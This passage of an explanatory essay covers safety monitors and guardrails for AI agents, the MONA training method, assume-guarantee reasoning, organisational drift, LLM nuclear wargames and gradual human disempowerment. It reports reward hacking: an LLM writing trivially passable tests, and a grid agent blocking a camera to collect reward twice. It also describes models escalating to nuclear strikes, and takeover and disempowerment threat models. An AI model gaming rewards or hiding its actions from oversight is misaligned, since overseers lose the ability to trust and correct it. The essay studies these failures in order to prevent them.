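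Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tried the method on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use an LLM. They used seven simulated scenarios and a threshold that caused no false alarms. The average warning time ranged from 0.01 seconds before the violation, which is far too short to brake, to 15.84 seconds, depending on the scenario. Stricter thresholds gave more time in some scenarios.

A theorem bounds the error in the method's calculated probability if there are enough past runs. The driving test used 30 runs per scenario, well below the required number, so the theorem didn't apply. The designers also have to choose the right facts for the monitor to track. If they leave out whether a pan is on the stove, the monitor will treat a harmless state and a dangerous one as the same.

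### Guardrails that can recover

The clearest case of an LLM agent in an unrecoverable state comes from a shopping task. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) gave agents an overfull online cart and a $50 budget, and let them remove at most five items before checkout.

Suppose the cart holds five items at $20 and five at $8, a total of $140. Removing the five expensive items leaves $40, which is within the budget. But if the agent starts by removing an $8 item, its other four removals can lower the total only to $52. The first removal made success impossible even though it brought the total closer to the budget.

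In the experiment, the LLM Llama-3.1-8B made this kind of mistake. It removed items without considering that it would have no removals left for more expensive ones. It met the budget for five of eight starting carts. GPT-4o met it for seven, as did a much smaller model that Pandya and colleagues had trained as a guardrail. Eight carts are too few for a precise comparison, but the result suggests that a capable model can sometimes plan far enough ahead without special training.

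Their guardrail is a safety filter for agents that work with text. It estimates

$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{t\ge 0}\;\ell(s_t)$$

where z is the agent's information about the world, π is any policy it could follow from now on, and ℓ is the safety margin in state s, such as the money left in the budget or the distance to the nearest obstacle. V is therefore the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does its best from now on. If V is negative, the state is unrecoverable. For the car in front of the wall, V is the barrier function d − v²/2b.

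The guardrail learns V in a simulator, using the fact that the smallest future margin is the smaller of the margin at the next step and the smallest margin after that. It learns a recovery policy at the same time. When an agent proposes an action with a negative V, the guardrail replaces it with a safer one.

The team tested this on an agent that steers a simulated vehicle between obstacles after reading a text description of the scene. They first let each guardrail do all the steering:

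| What did the steering | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrail trained on long-run outcomes | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained one step at a time on an LLM judge's ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| Policy trained one step at a time on near-ideal advice | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| Near-ideal filter with full information | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

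The third row shows that one-step training can work well if the advice at each step already accounts for the future. The near-ideal filter had computed which positions were recoverable, so the policy only had to learn to copy its choices. The LLM judge also rated whether an action would keep the vehicle safe later, but much less reliably.

In a second test, other LLMs drove and the guardrails intervened only when they detected danger. One monitor had learned to recognise actions that would cause a crash at the next step. Pairing it with the good one-step policy from the third row hardly helped, because by the time the monitor raised an alarm, the vehicle often could no longer avoid the crash. The one-second rule in front of the wall fails for the same reason. When that monitor refused to act instead, it had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended there, whereas a real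 car would have kept moving.

The guardrail trained on outcomes did best in this test, but it offers no guarantee. It tended to overestimate its ability to recover, and even when it did all the steering, it failed in almost a fifth of runs. It also needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions end in harm. Such a simulator is feasible for a shopping cart but much harder to build for an agent that writes emails to people.

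### Leaving the foresight to an overseer

Agents may also learn harmful plans because training rewards them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. If the hack takes several steps, each may look fine to whoever is checking.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over the whole task, so an early action gets credit for what it makes possible later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", cuts this link. The agent learns to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

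$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Later rewards don't count. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step makes sense.

In one experiment, an LLM wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. It earned one reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well, and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that a program could pass them without solving the problem. Its rewards were high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA on the same rewards produced better programs, because the LLM gained nothing at the test-writing stage from making the next stage easy.

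Another experiment used a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, and the camera then ends the game. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. An agent trained under MONA pushed in one box, as intended, while agents trained over a long enough horizon learned to block the camera. When the overseer's judgments were less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all. But even with very inaccurate judgments, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task without being long enough for it to learn to block the camera.

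The approval must not depend on actual outcomes. In a third experiment, an agent rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The correct decisions in the data depended on nationality, so an agent that used it would score higher. MONA normally prevented this. But when the approval came from having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result, the agent learned to describe some nationalities more favourably than others. Scoring the outcome had restored the reward for this trick, which no overseer had approved.

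MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as a program that recognises the tests and returns memorised answers. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. An agent trained with MONA also misses good plans that nobody understands in advance, like move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

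MONA's main limit against butterfly effects is the overseer's foresight. MONA removes the agent's incentive to seek out a harmful plan that the overseer would miss, but the agent can still stumble into harm that neither of them expects. If the overseer's chart omits the weir, the overseer will approve of drifting down the calm reach, and the agent will learn to do it. The steering experiment gives an idea of how much foresight matters. Both one-step policies learned from judgments about future safety. The one that learned from nearly ideal judgments failed 16% of the time, while the one that learned from an LLM's judgments failed 56% of the time.

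## Is the whole safe if every actor follows safe rules?

A system with many actors can be safe even if each actor checks only its own conduct. One example is the claim that cars never collide if they all obey RSS. This claim rests on *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which each actor promises to behave well as long as the others have behaved well so far. The method is a valid way to prove safety properties, although it looks circular because each actor's good behaviour depends on the others'.

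### Two programs that copy each other

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) explains the argument with two small programs. One controls a number c, the other a number d, and both numbers start at 0. The first keeps setting c to the current value of d, and the second keeps setting d to the current value of c.

Suppose the numbers c and d must both stay at 0 forever. The first program can guarantee that c will stay at 0 if d does, and the second can guarantee the reverse. Each number can change only after the other has, so neither ever changes.

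The same programs can also guarantee that c will eventually be 1 if d eventually is, and vice versa. Both guarantees hold, but both numbers stay at 0 forever. Staying at 0 is a safety property, so one program would have to violate it first, and it would break its guarantee by doing so because the other number would still be 0. Eventually reaching 1 is a liveness property, so there is no moment at which either program violates it, and each can wait for the other forever. The four cars that all give way to one another at a junction are stuck for a similar reason.

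The proof for safety properties works for any number of parties:

1. At the first step nobody has broken a promise yet, so everyone has to keep theirs.
2. Suppose everyone has kept their promises through step t. Then nobody has an excuse at step t + 1, so everyone keeps their promises there too.
3. By induction, everyone keeps their promises forever.

Whether the parties' promises keep the whole safe depends on how they are worded. If each party promised to behave well only at the steps where the other does, both could misbehave at the same step and blame each other. If each promised to behave well provided the other *always* does, one could misbehave first and be excused because the other misbehaved later. Abadi and Lamport therefore require each party's guarantee to stay true for at least one step longer than its assumption.

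Each party must also be able to keep its promises. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of automatic train doors, which must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency. These rules conflict in an emergency away from a platform, so a designer has to decide which rule takes priority before anyone can rely on either.

Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* shows that if a rule of this kind never proves anything false, it must fail to prove that some safe systems are safe.

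### How the argument breaks

The induction stops as soon as one party breaks its promise, because the others then no longer have to keep theirs. If 1,000 parties each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking their promise on any given day, the chance that all keep it for 30 days is about 5%. A party that never joined the agreement can violate its terms on the first day.

Assumptions can also fail together. If one driver brakes too late on a dry road, nearby drivers may be able to compensate. If a bridge suddenly frosts over, all the drivers on it lose grip at once, including those who would have compensated.

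Even if every actor follows its rules, the rules may not cover what matters. Suppose a reservoir holds 200,000 cubic metres of water and gains 1,000 a day, and each farm around it may pump up to 100 a day. If ten farms pump their full allowance, the level holds steady. If twenty do, it falls by 1,000 a day and the reservoir is dry after 200 days, although no farm has broken its rule. The rule limits how much each farm pumps but not the number of farms.

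The Mars Polar Lander spacecraft crashed because of a similar gap. Its legs produced brief false signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal for those legs. The software's engineers had been told that a signal from the legs meant touchdown, so the software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines too early. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, because the legs and the software both met their requirements. The software relied on an assumption about the signals that the legs did not satisfy.

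Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system and that somebody has to control it at that level. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026), she says that losses in which every part works as designed are becoming more common, largely because software allows more complicated designs. She starts with constraints on the whole system, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and then asks who or what enforces them. Her approach is compatible with assume-guarantee reasoning, which can supply the local rules once somebody has stated the constraint on the whole. But it does count against writing a sensible rule for each part and hoping that the rules together make the system safe.

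### How organisations drift towards danger

Local rules can also weaken over time. On 6 March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, then flooded and capsized. The British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, puts the death toll at 193.

Leveson describes how several ordinary arrangements combined. The ship was not on its usual route, and the loading ramp at Zeebrugge was too low to reach the ship's upper car deck at the highest tides, so crews filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The first officer normally stayed to check the doors but had gone to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, as was common practice. The captain couldn't see the doors from there and had no indicator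 light. The car deck had no dividers, which made it easy for vehicles to drive on and off but let the water run to one side as the ship turned.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, uses this accident to explain how organisations drift. Managers push for lower costs, workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both keep trying small changes. No opposing pressure is as steady, so working practices move towards the limit of what is safe. Backup defences can hide this movement, because skipping one check has no visible effect while the others hold.

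Suppose a ship sails safely if at least one of three people does a check, and each of them skips it independently:

| How often each person skips the check | Chance of disaster per sailing | Chance that a skipped check ends in disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 30% | 1 in 37 | 1 in 11 |

Someone who skips the check at first sees thousands of uneventful sailings and concludes that it hardly matters. One of the *Herald*'s sister ships had already sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, without incident. The danger is greater if the same pressure affects everyone. If all three skip the check whenever the ship is late, and it is late on one sailing in ten, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000.

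Some of the *Herald*'s crew did not do their jobs, so it is not a clean case of safe rules adding up to disaster. Justice Barry Sheen, who led the inquiry, blamed the captain, the first officer and the assistant bosun. But he also found that the company was "riddled with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, according to the *Los Angeles Times* report *Judge Blames 'Sloppiness' in Ferry Wreck*. In Rasmussen's view, preventing one slip in such an organisation only means that another will trigger the accident later.

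Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins help much, because people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns work only as long as they keep up the pressure. He thinks the most promising approach is to make the limits of safe operation visible to the people working near them, as a door light in the *Herald*'s wheelhouse would have done. Leveson adds that companies should list the assumptions behind a design and watch for changes in them, since most accidents follow such a change.

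### Simulated nuclear crises

Competing AI systems can also move towards danger together. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study at King's College London, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's cities.

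In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets. No model surrendered or chose any of the other seven concessions on the list. The most conciliatory action any model took, returning all forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9% of choices.

| Model | Games in which it used nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it at least threatened to destroy cities | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
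| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The astrophysicist Hiranya Peiris discussed these games that May in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice* (Peiris, 2026), she argues that the models' safety rules worked as designed and that "no move was by itself concerning", although the overall direction was. On this reading, the games are an example of the butterfly effect.

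The study doesn't support this. A nuclear strike is alarming whatever came before it, and nearly every game contained one. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn of one game. In another, GPT-5.2 went from a conventional assault on one turn to multiple nuclear strikes on the next. Payne reports that the models usually escalated step by step, which fits Peiris's description better. Still, a rule forbidding nuclear strikes, applied to each action separately, would have blocked the worst choices.

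The set-up also encouraged escalation more than Peiris suggests. In one scenario, the models read that "success requires decisive nuclear action" before the opponent was ready. Peiris mentions a human referee, but Payne describes fixed rules for calculating the result of each turn. Under those rules, the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The games are therefore weak evidence about what models would do in a real crisis, and Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

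They are more useful as an illustration of assume-guarantee reasoning. If both sides promise not to use nuclear weapons unless the other has already done so, and both keep the promise, neither side ever uses them. The one game without a nuclear strike was between two copies of GPT-5.2. It lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the game escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base, and GPT-5.2 lost.

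Accidents can break such a promise even when both players are restrained. In Payne's game, any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident. A direct nuclear threat is one step below a nuclear strike, so any accident turns it into a strike. A player who makes such threats for 20 turns has at least a 64% chance of launching a strike by accident. A player who never goes beyond announcing that it is considering nuclear weapons stays at least four steps below a strike, so no single accident can cause one. A rule about single actions can therefore prevent accidental strikes if it also forbids the actions up to three steps below a strike.

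### Losing control a little at a time

Some researchers fear that AI could cause a catastrophe through many small changes that no single actor intends. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, which would end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. In the usual picture, the catastrophe comes from a decisive event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing power. In the accumulative version, smaller harms that people normally discuss as social or ethical problems build up until they pass a critical threshold.

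*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, government and other major systems even if AI improves only gradually and no AI is openly hostile. Suppose every company replaces workers whenever software is cheaper. Companies and governments have reasons to take account of workers, who can strike and who pay taxes and spend their wages. If software does most of the work, those reasons weaken. By the time people want to reverse the change, they may no longer have the leverage.

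*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and then to people who can't afford basic necessities. Because no single AI or event is responsible, the paper suggests that managing the risk will depend in large part on how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs. Testing one model for safety before its release would not reveal this risk.

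*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. That assumption is doubtful if the losses provoke a reaction. Voters who lose their jobs may demand restrictions while they can still enforce them, which would slow or stop the process. The accounts would be more convincing if they specified where the critical thresholds lie and why people would fail to react before reaching them.

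Another objection, which Kasirzadeh quotes from the philosopher Toby Ord, is that a true existential catastrophe must be a single decisive moment at which humanity failed. The idea of an unrecoverable state partly reconciles this view with the idea of a gradual catastrophe. A boat that drifts off the lake into the calm reach passes a decisive point, even though nothing dramatic happens there. Similarly, a gradual loss of influence could have a last moment at which people could be sure of reversing it, and they might recognise that moment only afterwards. If they can always reverse the process, it may do great harm, but it is not an existential catastrophe.

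### Limiting the total

A rule against accumulation has to limit the sum of what everybody does. If n actors each take an amount xᵢ, and the system can bear a total of C, the constraint is

$$x_1+x_2+\dots+x_n\le C$$

No actor can check this alone, but a regulator can turn it into local rules by giving each actor a quota and keeping the total at or below C. With twenty farms around the reservoir, each could pump 50 cubic metres a day. A new farm could start pumping only if others gave up part of their quotas. Each farm would again have a rule it could check on its own, and if all of them obeyed, the reservoir would not run dry. The quotas would still fail in a drought, because they are all based on the same inflow.

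The regulator also has to act early enough. Rasmussen notes that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop detailed safety rules. Suppose a country wants AI to make less than 60% of certain important decisions, and AI's share is rising by three percentage points a year. If a rule takes ten years to prepare and then stops the rise at once, work on it has to begin by the time the share reaches 30%. The 30-point rise during preparation corresponds to the distance a car travels while its driver is reacting, before the brakes are applied.

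Kulveit and colleagues suggest moderating the growth of AI's influence and finding ways to strengthen people's influence. A barrier function could slow AI's growth in influence as it nears a limit, but only if that influence can be expressed as a number. Unlike the water level in a reservoir, human influence might require separate measures for wages, votes, ownership and the power to overrule an AI. A country could stay within its limit on AI decisions and still lose control if officials approved whatever the AI recommended.
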